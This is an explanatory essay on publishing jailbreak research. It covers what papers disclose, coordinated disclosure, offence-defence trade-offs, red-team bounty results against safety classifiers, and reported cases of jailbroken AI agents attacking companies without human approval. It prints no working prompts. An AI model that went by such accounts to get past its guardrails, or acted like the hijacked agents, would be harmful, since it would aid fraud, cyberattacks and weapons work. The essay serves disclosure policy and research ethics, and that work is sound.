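# Publishing jailbreak examples in academic papers: what researchers print, withhold, report and anonymise

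## What does a jailbreak paper disclose, and to whom?

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. The companies that offer these models to the public try to stop them from helping with serious harm, such as fraud or making weapons. The training, filters and monitors they use for this are called guardrails. A jailbreak (or guardrail bypass) is an input that gets a model to produce what its guardrails should block. Some jailbreaks work for a single request, while a universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests.

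When researchers publish a jailbreak, they show the developer, meaning the company or group that makes the model and can change its guardrails, where those guardrails fail. They also help everyone else judge how far to trust the guardrails. But they can also give the jailbreak to anyone who reads the paper. How much they give away depends on what they publish, which can be anything from one sentence in an abstract to a folder of running code.

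### What a paper can reveal

Partnership on AI, a multistakeholder organisation with a project on publication norms, points out that a machine-learning study usually has several components, which authors can release separately and in more or less detail. The possible contents of a jailbreak paper are listed below, roughly from least to most usable by an attacker.

1. *That a weakness exists.* An attacker learns only that looking for it is worth the time.
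2. *Success rates.* The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which a jailbreak produces a response judged harmful. The judge is often another language model, which researchers call a judge model. If it counts 40 harmful responses in 100 attempts, the rate is 40 per cent. Rates broken down by model or topic show an attacker where the guardrails are weakest.
3. *The general class of attack.* The authors name the family without explaining the member, which narrows an attacker's search.
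4. *The method.* A competent reader can rebuild the jailbreak from the description, with some work.
5. *Redacted transcripts.* Redaction means removing or replacing parts of an example so that it shows the finding without being usable.
6. *Full harmful outputs.* Here the model's answer is itself the hazard, and a reader needs no jailbreak to use it.
7. *Working prompts or templates.* A template is a prompt with a gap for the request. Copying one takes no skill, and a template for a universal jailbreak serves for many requests.
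8. *Code that generates new jailbreaks.* If the developer blocks every prompt in the paper, the code may still produce others.

An artefact is anything a study could release besides its text, such as prompts, templates, code, transcripts or scores. Authors can put artefacts under gated access, releasing them only to people whose identity and purpose have been checked. Partnership on AI recommends considering this "ask for access" approach but admits that vetting the people who ask is hard.

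This order is only rough. A clear account of the method may help a skilled attacker more than a dozen redacted transcripts would, and a full output on a dull subject may do no harm. Printing one item can also reveal another. Partnership on AI describes a hypothetical organisation that withholds part of its research but misjudges which parts are safe to print, and a student reconstructs the whole system from the rest. Authors who leave out a prompt but describe all its properties could make the same mistake.

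### Dual use and marginal uplift

Nearly everything on the list is dual use. For example, a developer needs the prompt to test a fix, but an attacker can copy it.

In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) considered an existing checklist that covers whether a study's products could have a military application, harm or oppress a group, or help somebody manipulate people. They observed that for security research on language technology, the answer will typically be yes. Because almost every paper in the field would get the same answer, the checklist cannot help an author decide between printing a jailbreak's success rate and printing its template.

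Marginal uplift, the help a publication gives an attacker beyond what was already available, separates cases better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a template already circulating online gets past a certain model's guardrails in 70 of 100 attempts, and a new paper prints one that succeeds in 72. The attacker gains very little. If the best public jailbreak for that model had succeeded in only 2 of 100 attempts, the same paper would help the attacker much more. Uplift also depends on the reader's skill. Downloadable code gives a new ability to somebody who could not have written it from the method section, but only saves an afternoon for somebody who could.

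The baseline also changes over time. Partnership on AI suggests that authors ask how likely another group is to make the same discovery if they don't publish, and how soon. If another group would make it next month, withholding it delays disclosure by a month. Authors have to guess, because nobody can observe what would have happened without publication. They also have an interest in the answer, because a low estimate of uplift lets them print more.

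### Three separate decisions

Researchers who publish a jailbreak paper have to decide what to print, whom to tell before printing, and whether to name the product they tested. These decisions are easy to confuse. A reader may take "we followed responsible disclosure" to mean that the researchers wrote to the developer, left out the dangerous prompts, or hid the product's name. Strictly, the phrase refers only to writing to the developer.

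An invented case shows how distinct the decisions are. Three researchers find a universal jailbreak for a popular commercial chatbot. Below are four papers they might publish, each after the first differing from the previous one in a single decision.

| Version | What the paper prints | Whom the authors tell first | How the paper refers to the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Working templates and code | The developer, 90 days ahead | By name |
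| B | Success rates and general class | The developer, 90 days ahead | By name |
| C | Success rates and general class | Nobody | By name |
| D | Success rates and general class | Nobody | "A commercial chatbot" |

A reasonable person could defend any of these versions. Version A looks reckless in print, but the developer has had three months to respond. Version D looks the most careful because it contains no prompt and embarrasses no company. But the developer may never learn that the paper concerns its product, and the jailbreak will still work for the next person who finds it. Researchers can also tell the developer more than they publish. In version B, they can send the developer every template they have and print none.

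Choices about what to print, withhold, report and anonymise affect one another in practice. If a paper prints a working template but withholds the product's name, a reader can identify the product by trying the template on the few likely candidates. Once the flaw has been fixed, printing more detail is less risky.

It is often hard to work out whom to tell about a jailbreak, because one found on one model may work on others. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), a paper on how organisations test AI systems by attacking them, gives this as a reason for disclosure centres that would send a report to everyone affected. Some affected models may be open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters and the developer cannot patch the copies. Lent and colleagues still recommend making a best effort to alert whoever provides or hosts the model.

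Sometimes there is no obvious recipient for a report. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, describes such a case in *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. It had issued a notice about a weakness shared by every machine-learning classifier trained in a certain standard way. The inventors of the training algorithm could not fix other people's products, and CERT/CC had no easy way to find out which products used it.

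Authors may also unintentionally reveal a flaw to a company through peer review. Lent and colleagues retell a dilemma from earlier work on security ethics. A reviewer who works in industry receives an anonymous manuscript that reveals a severe flaw in software the reviewer's employer supports. Telling the employer would protect users but break the confidentiality of peer review. Lent and colleagues remark that the reviewer would probably never have faced this problem if the authors had planned from the start to contact the company.

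### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

The standard procedure in software security is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, often called responsible disclosure, which means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishing after an agreed time. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* reduces the procedure to two questions. Everyone involved keeps asking what they should do about what they know, and who else needs to know what and when, until the answers are "nothing" and "nobody".

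The three researchers in the example first send the developer a private report with a summary of the flaw, a proof of concept (here, the working template) and an assessment of the likely impact. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide for software makers and online services, lists these as the contents of an ideal report. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with the National Security Agency and with Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts. If the developer does not answer, or if many developers are involved, the researchers can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which passes information between the parties.

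The developer then acknowledges the report. CISA suggests doing this within two to three business days and handling reports through a channel separate from ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook a report or leak it by accident. The developer next checks whether the report is accurate and how urgent it is, since some reports describe known problems and others omit details needed to reproduce the flaw.

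The developer then works on a fix and, if it follows CISA's advice, shares the fix with the researchers so they can confirm it works. The fix for ordinary software is usually a patch. Fixing a language model is seldom that simple, because the flaw may be spread throughout the model.

All this happens during an embargo, the period between the private report and publication. CISA leaves its length to the parties, who may agree on a fixed term, a minimum, a maximum or a starting point for negotiation. For papers on language technology, Lent and colleagues recommend contacting the relevant parties 60 to 90 days before publication. Waiting longer can also add risk. CISA warns that malicious actors may discover the flaw independently in the meantime, and that every additional participant makes a leak more likely. CERT/CC treats evidence that somebody is already exploiting a flaw as a strong reason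 to publish sooner.

Publication ends the embargo, but the risk can remain. In CERT/CC's sequence, deployment of a patch comes after public awareness because users of installed software still have to apply it. The developer of a hosted chatbot can change it for everyone at once, but each person running a downloaded copy of an open-weight model decides whether to replace it.

Someone who finds a flaw is under little obligation to report it privately. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, which requires US federal agencies to adopt disclosure policies, says that anyone who holds information about a flaw can publish it at any time without notice, though legal consequences may follow. Organisations therefore try to encourage private reports through bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and safe harbours, which are developers' promises not to sue or ban researchers who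 test in good faith and follow stated rules.

### Full disclosure and silence

The main alternative to coordinated disclosure is full public disclosure, in which the finder releases everything, usually including working attack code. The finder may warn the maker shortly beforehand, at the same time, or never. According to CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices*, people who favour full disclosure argue that customers learn the full extent of the problem and can demand action, and that other researchers can reproduce the finding, which a partial account may not allow.

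The opposite course is for the finder to tell nobody about the flaw, or sign an agreement that forbids telling, and hope that no attacker discovers it too. CERT/CC notes that evidence on how well this works is hard to find because the flaws are hidden by definition. Makers sometimes prefer silence to avoid bad press.

Between the two, CERT/CC lists private disclosure, where the maker informs only its own customers, and limited disclosure, where the public learns of the flaw but not the technical details, so that attackers need longer to exploit it. A jailbreak paper with redacted examples is a limited disclosure. These categories mostly describe how much is disclosed, not who is told first. A coordinated process can end in full or limited publication, and authors who redact heavily may never have contacted the developer.

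### Where the procedure came from

CERT/CC has coordinated disclosures since its founding in 1988 and first published its guide in 2017. The guide's authors say that they have no power to set a standard and that many of the controversies have no single right answer. Some evidence suggests that the practice works for software. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on flaw reporting for AI, cites studies in which third-party disclosure improved security and led to faster patches.

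The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/IEC 29147, a standard on vulnerability disclosure, in February 2014 and replaced it with a second edition in October 2018. That edition remains current, although the organisation now lists it for revision. The standard is written for vendors rather than for researchers deciding which examples to print, and it gives requirements and recommendations on how to receive reports and announce remedies.

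The closer precedent for that question is *The Menlo Report* (Kenneally, Dittrich and colleagues, 2012), which adapts the Belmont Report of 1979, the founding American statement on the ethics of research with human subjects, to research on information and communication technology. It keeps Belmont's three principles. Respect for persons requires informed consent and protection for people who cannot decide for themselves. Beneficence requires researchers to avoid harm and to weigh probable benefits against probable harms. Justice concerns the fair distribution of burdens and benefits. *The Menlo Report* adds a fourth principle, respect for law and public interest, which includes being transparent about methods and results and accountable for one's actions.

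An ethics board that asks only whether a study has human subjects may find nothing to review in a study that jailbreaks a chatbot. In their report, Kenneally, Dittrich and colleagues proposed asking instead whether the research could harm people, including those who took no part in it. They also listed malicious actors among the stakeholders researchers must consider, arguing that such actors read published research and can use details of a flaw to cause widespread harm.

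Two of the report's principles can conflict over whether to print a working jailbreak template. Beneficence counts against printing it if attackers would gain much from it, while transparency about methods and results counts in favour, because other researchers need the template to check the claim. The report is addressed to publication review committees as well as researchers, and it recommends no particular means of enforcement.

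## Does publishing a jailbreak help defenders more than attackers?

A printed jailbreak template reaches people who maintain guardrails and people who want to get past them at the same time. Whether printing it reduces harm depends on which group can do more with it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists the factors that decide this for research of any kind. It takes the term "offence-defence balance" from international relations, where it means how easy attacking is compared with defending, and applies it to a piece of knowledge. The paper leaves out every benefit of open science other than security, so even a clear finding that a publication helps attackers would not settle whether to publish it.

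### Shevlane and Dafoe's factors

Publication gives attackers little if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or heard it from other attackers anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. It also gives them little if they never read the paper, cannot follow it, or lack the other skills and equipment an attack needs. The people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Ready-made attack code and working jailbreak templates widen that zone to include people who could use them but not write them.

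Researchers often defend publishing by saying that another group would soon have published the same thing. Partnership on AI advises authors to estimate how soon. Shevlane and Dafoe want authors to ignore this argument and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. The difference matters for jailbreaks because fifty papers may together help attackers a great deal, even if each author can truthfully claim to have added almost nothing.

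Publication helps defenders most when they did not already know of the problem, when it draws more people into working on a solution, and when a good solution exists and can spread easily. Software flaws meet most of these conditions. The maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers are also fairly likely to find such flaws on their own.

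Shevlane and Dafoe contrast software with physical locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace each building's lock system. He came from computer security, where publishing was normal, but locksmiths called him irresponsible.

Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that publishing AI research helps defenders as much as publishing software flaws does. When OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, an early text generator, in 2019, both the company and its critics borrowed arguments from software security. Shevlane and Dafoe objected that misuse of AI often exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software patch can change the way people recognise each other by voice. Automatic detection may not help much either,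 since attackers can train their systems to evade it, and checking telephone calls might require surveillance. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

That argument does not carry over directly to jailbreaks. A jailbreak defeats guardrails that a developer controls, which makes it more like a software flaw than a faked voice. But the attacker may get help with fraud or a weapon, and the public has no patch for those harms. The guardrail may be the only thing anyone can fix quickly, so the factors need to be tested separately on jailbreaks.

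### Would attackers find the jailbreak anyway?

For some models, attackers would almost certainly find a jailbreak without the published example. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. Publishing one more example for either model would add little.

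Other guardrails take much longer to get past. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested the filters that Anthropic puts around its Claude models to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants were invited to find jailbreaks that would work on eight target questions. Against an older set of filters, they sent 695,000 queries and found 13 serious weaknesses, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Four of these worked on all eight questions, and finding one took 27 hours on average. Against a redesigned filter, participants sent 226,000 queries and found two serious weaknesses. Only one worked on all eight questions, and it took 100 hours to find.

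The hours are self-reported and the counts are small, but they give a rough idea of how much a printed template would help an attacker. It would save days of work for someone with the skill to find the jailbreak, and someone without that skill might never have found it otherwise. Authors know how long their own search took, which is better evidence of whether attackers would have the jailbreak anyway than a general remark that attackers are resourceful.

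The question is harder to answer because jailbreaking requires little skill. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 people who had been attacking language models in late 2022 and early 2023. They observed that people could now hack a computer using ordinary language, without special training. They also cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which people without relevant expertise jailbroke models effectively.

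Printing a jailbreak matters a great deal when few people can invent one but anybody can copy it. It matters less when anybody can invent one, which was closer to the situation with popular chatbots in early 2023. The results from Cunningham and colleagues suggest that inventing jailbreaks has since become much harder, at least for weapons-related requests to one developer's models, though copying them is no harder than before.

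### Can the developer fix it?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. But they say Google has defended its lack of a disclosure programme for jailbreaks by arguing that fixes require long-term work across several disciplines.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a fix. A language model has no single faulty line of code to replace, so the developer must either retrain the model to refuse or add a filter that checks its inputs or outputs. Either can stop the prompt that the researchers reported, but a reworded version may still work, and the developer can't prove that every such version will fail.

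General-purpose defences have a poor record. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) note in *Rapid Response* that attackers had publicly broken even state-of-the-art defences within hours of release. The researchers therefore tried the less ambitious approach of letting some attacks succeed, noticing them quickly and blocking everything similar.

In their best method, the developer observes one successful jailbreak, a language model writes up to 1,000 variations of it aimed at different harmful requests, and the developer trains a filter on those variations together with harmless queries. Peng and colleagues tried this with six kinds of attack on three models from 2023 and 2024. After one example of each kind, the attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for further attacks of the same kinds, and by a factor of more than 15 for modified versions that the filter had not been trained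 on. Adding the full 1,000 variations to the training data cut the share of attacks that the filter let through from about 12 per cent to about 1.3 per cent.

This is the best evidence against the claim that a jailbreak can never really be fixed, but it has limits. The modified attacks came from a fixed list, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the filter learns might design attacks around it. The method also depends on the developer noticing the jailbreak in time. It suits harms that build up over many requests, but not cases where a single answer can cause serious damage before the developer blocks the next one.

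The result also supports private reporting more than publication. An example sent privately is enough for the filter, so publishing it helps only defenders whom nobody contacted.

Developers can also rebuild the guardrail, as Anthropic did after its own testers found weaknesses in the older filters. The redesigned filter used about 50 per cent more computing than its predecessor, so Cunningham and colleagues spent much of their effort reducing that. Their final system used less than a fortieth of that computing and flagged 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic. In over 1,700 hours of attempts, no participant found a jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all eight questions. However, expert attackers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues accept that no defence is perfectly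 robust.

A fix for a jailbreak is usually partial. It makes the next jailbreak harder, at best across a whole class of attack. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, publication favours defenders less for jailbreaks than for software flaws, but a good deal more than for master keys.

### Users whom the fix does not reach

Defenders have an even bigger advantage with hosted models than with ordinary software, because users don't have to install a fix. That advantage disappears when the same jailbreak works on other companies' models. Each company has to make its own fix, and a company that first learns of the jailbreak from a published paper starts fixing it on the same day attackers can start using it.

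Open-weight models are closer to the master-key case, because old copies still work after the developer releases a safer version. A company that offers another developer's open-weight model to the public can put a filter in front of it, and two of the three models that Peng and colleagues protected were open-weight. But someone who downloads a model to misuse it will not install a filter.

Jailbreaks for open-weight models stay usable for longest, but printing one may add little to what attackers can already do if an uncensored version of similar ability exists. People who want an unguarded open-weight model may not need a jailbreak, because others have already released versions with the guardrails removed. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes an attacker, observed by Cisco's security group Talos, who gave up on a model that refused and switched to an uncensored version,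 which did the task.

### The exposure window

This example uses invented numbers to show how these factors affect timing. Suppose researchers report a jailbreak privately to one developer on day 0 and can publish a working template either that day or on day 90. Two groups might misuse it: people who learn it from the paper and a few attackers who already have it. The table gives how many days each group can use the jailbreak.

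| Situation | Readers, if published on day 0 | Readers, if published on day 90 | Existing attackers, if published on day 0 | Existing attackers, if published on day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer fixes it on day 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| A second developer hears of it only from the paper and needs 30 days | 30 | 30 | 30 | 120 |
| The developer ignores the private report but acts within 15 days of publication | 15 | 15 | 15 | 105 |
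| Nobody can fix it | No end | No end, from day 90 | No end | No end |

If the developer fixes a jailbreak on day 30, publishing it on day 0 gives the paper's readers 30 days to use it against users. Waiting until day 90 avoids that exposure. This is the usual argument for an embargo, and it is a good one when the developer fixes the jailbreak.

When nobody can fix the jailbreak, an embargo only delays the harm. The delay has some value if the developer later withdraws the model. If that happens after a year, a 90-day embargo gives readers 275 days to use the jailbreak instead of 365. This doesn't apply to open-weight models, because the developer can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

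The middle rows support openness. If a developer responds only to publicity, withholding a jailbreak for 90 days doesn't help the developer, and it gives attackers who already have the jailbreak 90 more days to use it. The second developer's customers are in much the same position.

How much this matters depends on the size of the two groups. Suppose 500 readers would misuse the template and five attackers already have it. For the first developer, the embargo cuts the total from 15,150 attacker-days (505 people for 30 days) to 150. For the second developer, it raises the total slightly, from 15,150 to 15,600. If the researchers also warn the second developer on day 0, and it too needs 30 days, its total falls to 150 as well. In this example, warning the second developer does about as much good as the embargo.

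If there were instead 500 existing attackers and five readers, the embargo would barely help the first developer's customers and would leave the second developer's customers exposed for far longer. Researchers rarely know the real numbers. Counting days also gives a jailbreak that produces a rude joke the same weight as one that produces instructions for making a nerve agent.

### The case for openness

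Security through obscurity means relying on attackers' ignorance of how a system works or where it is weak. Security researchers have long distrusted it, because attackers find out anyway while people who could have helped with the defence stay uninformed. People make the same argument in debates about AI. Shevlane and Dafoe describe how the team behind Grover, a model for generating fake news, used it to justify releasing their work. They also cite the legal scholar Peter Swire, who contrasted open-source software with a minefield. Software flaws are hard to keep secret and programmers who learn of them can repair the code, whereas an army has little to learn from publishing where its mines are.

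A chatbot is more like software here. Anybody with an account can test it thousands of times, and the usual penalty is losing the account. Keeping a guardrail's failure secret is therefore unlikely to protect anyone for long, and it leaves customers and governments trusting the guardrail too much. The argument for publishing a particular template is weaker, because the public can learn that a guardrail fails without being able to copy the input that defeats it. Other researchers may still need that input to replicate the result.

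Publishing a jailbreak also looks less risky when it is already circulating. Inie and colleagues found that people posted jailbreaks on social media within hours of each major model's release, and that developers learned from the public collections. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many jailbreakers still publish on X, partly because the developers' bounty programmes would bind them to secrecy. Reprinting a well-known prompt adds very little risk, particularly since FAR.AI, the safety non-profit that Gleave leads, has found that developers tend to patch widely circulated prompts. Little of this applies to a jailbreak that first appears in a paper.

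Another argument is that a long embargo does more harm if attackers find flaws faster, because more of them will already have the jailbreak while the embargo runs. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes an attackers' server found by Google's threat researchers. The system on it compared the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, looked for the flaw, wrote an attack and ran it with no human involved. Google also counted 22 attacks in August 2026 on flaws that had no patch yet, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025.

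The same automation shortens the time between publishing a method and somebody using it. It even weakens the argument from software security that advocates of openness rely on, because users who are slow to install a patch now have less time before an attack. Faster attacks are a reason to warn every affected developer sooner, but not much of a reason to publish the template sooner.

### The case for restraint

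What an attacker gains from a jailbreak depends on what the model can do, and models keep improving. Jailbreaks tend to make models less capable, though this is less reassuring than it once was. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent with one and 49 per cent with the other. But *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that a well-resourced attacker could evade the guardrails on several later Claude models while keeping nearly all of their ability.

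Some harms are also irreversible. A developer who blocks a jailbreak cannot take back instructions the model has already given. Publication is irreversible too, whereas authors who withhold a template can still print it later, once the developer has fixed the problem or the model has gone out of use. This is a reason to wait when authors are unsure how much harm a template could do, although waiting has the drawbacks set out in the table.

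Ease of copying is another reason to withhold jailbreak templates. A reader can use a published template in a few seconds, even if an expert took 100 hours to find it, and far more people can copy a template than can rebuild one from a method section.

People who want much more disclosure often accept this point. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accuse developers of using confidentiality agreements to protect their reputations, and they want the public to know how often guardrails fail. But they still think it is unsafe to post a powerful jailbreak openly until the developer has patched it. They object to developers suppressing findings indefinitely, which a short embargo doesn't require.

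The case for withholding is therefore strongest for a new universal jailbreak that gets past a strong guardrail on a dangerous subject and still works. It is weak for a prompt that has been on social media for months, or for one that beats a guardrail almost any prompt could beat. Most jailbreaks fall between these cases, and whether to withhold them depends heavily on whether the developer will act on a private report.

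### Have people misused published jailbreaks?

The clearest evidence comes from Google's January 2025 study of attackers who used its Gemini model. Computer Weekly reports that Google saw a "handful" of low-effort attempts to use publicly known jailbreak prompts. In one, a member of an advanced persistent threat group (skilled and usually state-backed hackers) copied public prompts into Gemini. TechTarget reports that these attempts failed to get past the model's guardrails.

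Google's report is direct evidence that attackers copy jailbreaks from public sources, which some supporters of openness treat as hypothetical. It is also evidence that the copies didn't work, but Google was reporting on its own product, and a developer is more likely to notice crude attempts that fail than subtle ones that succeed.

Attackers in later cases were more successful. In February 2026 Google described an underground market in jailbreak services, including Xanthorox, which its sellers advertised as an independent, privately hosted AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that Google discovered Xanthorox actually ran on several commercial products, including Gemini. People willing to pay for such a service may lack the skill or patience to find a jailbreak themselves. If so, they are in the Goldilocks zone,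 and a free template could replace what they now buy.

By contrast, Talos researchers found that attackers rarely needed a sophisticated jailbreak. They collected logs of prompts that attackers had left on their own machines while using AI coding tools. Most of these attackers had persuaded the models to help without any sophisticated technique, across products. Biasini also reports that skill made a large difference to what attackers achieved afterwards, with novices producing tools that worked but were limited. For this kind of cybercrime, a clever new jailbreak in an academic paper would have given most of them little that they needed. The same may not hold for biological or chemical weapons, where some developers have built much stronger guardrails.

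In the autumn of 2026 two security companies described attacks that AI agents had largely carried out themselves. Symantec had set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and attackers sent it the complete instructions for their agent, including a jailbreak. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026), the attackers instructed the agent to find targets, steal data and install cryptocurrency-mining software without asking a human for approval. Symantec's researchers found nothing new in the individual techniques but thought that combining them in one agent lowered the skill an attacker needed. *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a November report by Malbear Labs that a jailbroken DeepSeek agent had spent two weeks attacking a European telecommunications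 company.

The most alarming claims are second-hand. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram has been training members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attack planning, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. If the Boko Haram report is accurate, jailbreaking has spread well beyond technically skilled groups.

Counts of AI-assisted attacks don't show how many involved jailbreaks. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 289 cyberattacks from January 2023 to 17 November 2026 in which attackers used AI or credible sources suspect that they did. Of these, 177 date from 2026, compared with 80 in all of 2025. The database's maintainers stress that they count published reports, so part of the rise may come from companies writing up more cases. Many of the attackers may also have used models that never refused, and so needed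 no jailbreak.

None of the cases above includes evidence that the attacker took a jailbreak from an academic paper. This doesn't show that papers are harmless, because the investigators were mainly trying to establish what attackers did with AI, not where their jailbreaks came from. Prompts also don't come with citations, so an attacker who copies one from a forum may not know that someone else adapted it from a paper. Researchers may also have collected the prompts in their papers from forums.

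Talos has the attackers' logs and Symantec has a complete set of captured instructions. Researchers could look for a link between published jailbreaks and attacks by comparing both with the templates in papers and checking which appeared first.

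## What do authors of published papers actually do?

Published papers often contain no sign that the researchers weighed the risks before deciding what to print, although advocates of both openness and restraint assume that they do. The advice from Lent and colleagues about warning developers, discussed earlier, was based on a survey of 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology. They found no discussion of ethics in 41 of the papers, and no statement in any of the 80 that the researchers had told a developer before publishing.

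### How the survey worked

Lent and colleagues took their papers from the ACL Anthology, the online archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They searched for "security" alongside terms such as "adversarial", "backdoor" and "inversion", and kept the results whose title or abstract clearly concerned security. They left "attack" and "defense" out of the search to avoid influencing the results. This gave them 60 papers from 2019 to 2023 and 20 from 2024.

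They also estimated how much of the field their survey covered. They started from 11 widely cited papers on language technology, collected 223,078 works that cited them, and used a keyword filter to narrow these to 2,782 on security. About 200 of those had appeared at the association's venues, and the survey's sample included 70 of them, or roughly a third.

Lent and colleagues classified the papers generously. To decide whether a paper discussed ethics, they looked for a dedicated section, then read the parts where such remarks usually appear, and finally searched the whole text for "ethic". For coordinated disclosure, they also read the footnotes and searched for words such as "disclose", "contact" and "company". They followed links to code and recorded the code as missing if the link was dead or the repository contained only a readme file.

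### What the 80 papers contained

Misuse, meaning malicious use of the work, was the harm authors mentioned most often, appearing in 37 per cent of the papers. Lent and colleagues coded dual use separately and found no paper that discussed it.

Authors also disagreed about whether their work carried any risk. Some who proposed defences wrote that misuse was unlikely or impossible. Another team worried that attackers would study its defence to get round it.

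Thirty-six per cent of the papers had no usable code. Lent and colleagues count this as a failing because security researchers normally expect a public disclosure to come with code that other defenders can use. They argue that attackers will find time to rebuild an attack from a description, while defenders have other work to do. But the figure includes both authors who withheld code to prevent misuse and those who never got round to uploading it. Anyone who thinks researchers should sometimes withhold a working attack would approve of some of these omissions, but the survey gives no way to tell which.

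### What the survey can't tell us about jailbreaks

Few of these papers are specifically about jailbreaks. Lent and colleagues did not include the word in their search terms, and they excluded preprints, where many attack papers appear. The two excluded preprints they give as examples, by Zou and colleagues and by Mehrotra and colleagues, are both well-known jailbreak papers. Lent and colleagues fear that practice is substantially worse outside reviewed venues, but they did not measure it.

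Most of the 80 papers also studied old or open models. Many used BERT and RoBERTa, language models from Google and Meta that were no longer state of the art, and others used small models the researchers had trained themselves. Researchers who attack their own model have no outside developer to warn. Lent and colleagues argue that BERT and RoBERTa are still used widely enough to justify a report, though it is unclear what either company would do with one. These reasons for not reporting do not apply to the papers on newer commercial models, including OpenAI's, but those papers also did not make clear whether anyone had told the company.

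None of the 80 papers mentions a report to a company. Researchers may have sent reports without mentioning them, but the omission leaves readers with no information about whether a published attack is likely to work today. Lent and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Carlini and colleagues, from outside their sample, as a good example. It records that the researchers reported the flaw to OpenAI and published after the company had responded and reduced the risk.

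### What Lent and colleagues recommend

They advise researchers to weigh the harm of doing a study against the harm of not doing it, and to design the study to reduce harm, before running the first experiment. They want this explained in the body of the paper instead of in a statement added at the end. They also recommend including languages with few digital resources and seeking the consent of the communities that speak them. English appeared in 97 per cent of the sample, and only one paper worked with a truly low-resource language.

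Lent and colleagues want researchers to give the 60 to 90 days' notice described earlier and to say in the paper that they did. If a small group made the model, researchers can email that group or post a report on the platform that hosts the model. If coordinated disclosure isn't possible, they should try to reach other affected parties, decide whether publishing is still appropriate, and explain their reasoning in the paper.

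Authors should also release code that demonstrates the attack when appropriate, and explain in the paper when it is not. Lent and colleagues add that authors who think their code is too dangerous to release should ask whether to publish at all. That goes too far for jailbreaks, because a success rate can be worth publishing without code.

The request for an explanation is the easiest on the list to meet, since it takes only a sentence or two. It would do a lot of good by letting readers distinguish restraint from neglect. Giving notice takes more work. Lent and colleagues acknowledge that their field rewards researchers for testing ever more models, but one person has to write each report and another has to read it.

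### Two other counts

*On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviews 16 papers describing 15 prototypes that use language models to attack computer systems, usually to automate penetration tests, which are authorised break-in attempts. Happe and Cito started from two early papers, one of them their own, and added later work that cited either. Thirteen of the prototypes came with some mention of ethics, but only one paper mentioned an ethics board. Ten papers came with full code. The set is small, and three of the 16 papers are by Happe and Cito, who say they lean towards releasing tools.

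The third count, in *Ethics of Computer Security and Privacy Research* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), is much larger and began with 3,756 papers from three leading security conferences. A keyword filter picked out 963 that might discuss ethics, and the researchers read these and confirmed that 819 did. Of those, 206 mentioned responsible disclosure before publication.

| | Lent and colleagues | Happe and Cito | Li and colleagues |
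|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Security of language technology | Language models as attack tools | Computer security in general |
| Years | 2019–2024 | 2023–2025 | 2010–2022 |
| Size | 80 papers | 16 papers, 15 prototypes | 3,756 papers |
| Discuss ethics | 49% | 87% | 22% |
| Declare a report before publication | None | Not counted | 5% |

Ranking the three fields by these percentages would be a mistake. Li and colleagues counted every paper at the conferences, including work on cryptography that may raise no ethical problem. Happe and Cito chose only papers about attack tools, whose authors could hardly overlook the possibility of misuse. They also counted anything from a paragraph on possible abuse to a full section as a "yes", while Li and colleagues required a paper to both raise a concern and give some account of what the researchers did about it.

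The periods also differ, and habits were changing. At the three conferences, the share of papers that addressed ethics roughly tripled or quadrupled between the first two years and the last two, with jumps after organisers began asking authors to address it (see "Who can hold authors to a disclosure norm?").

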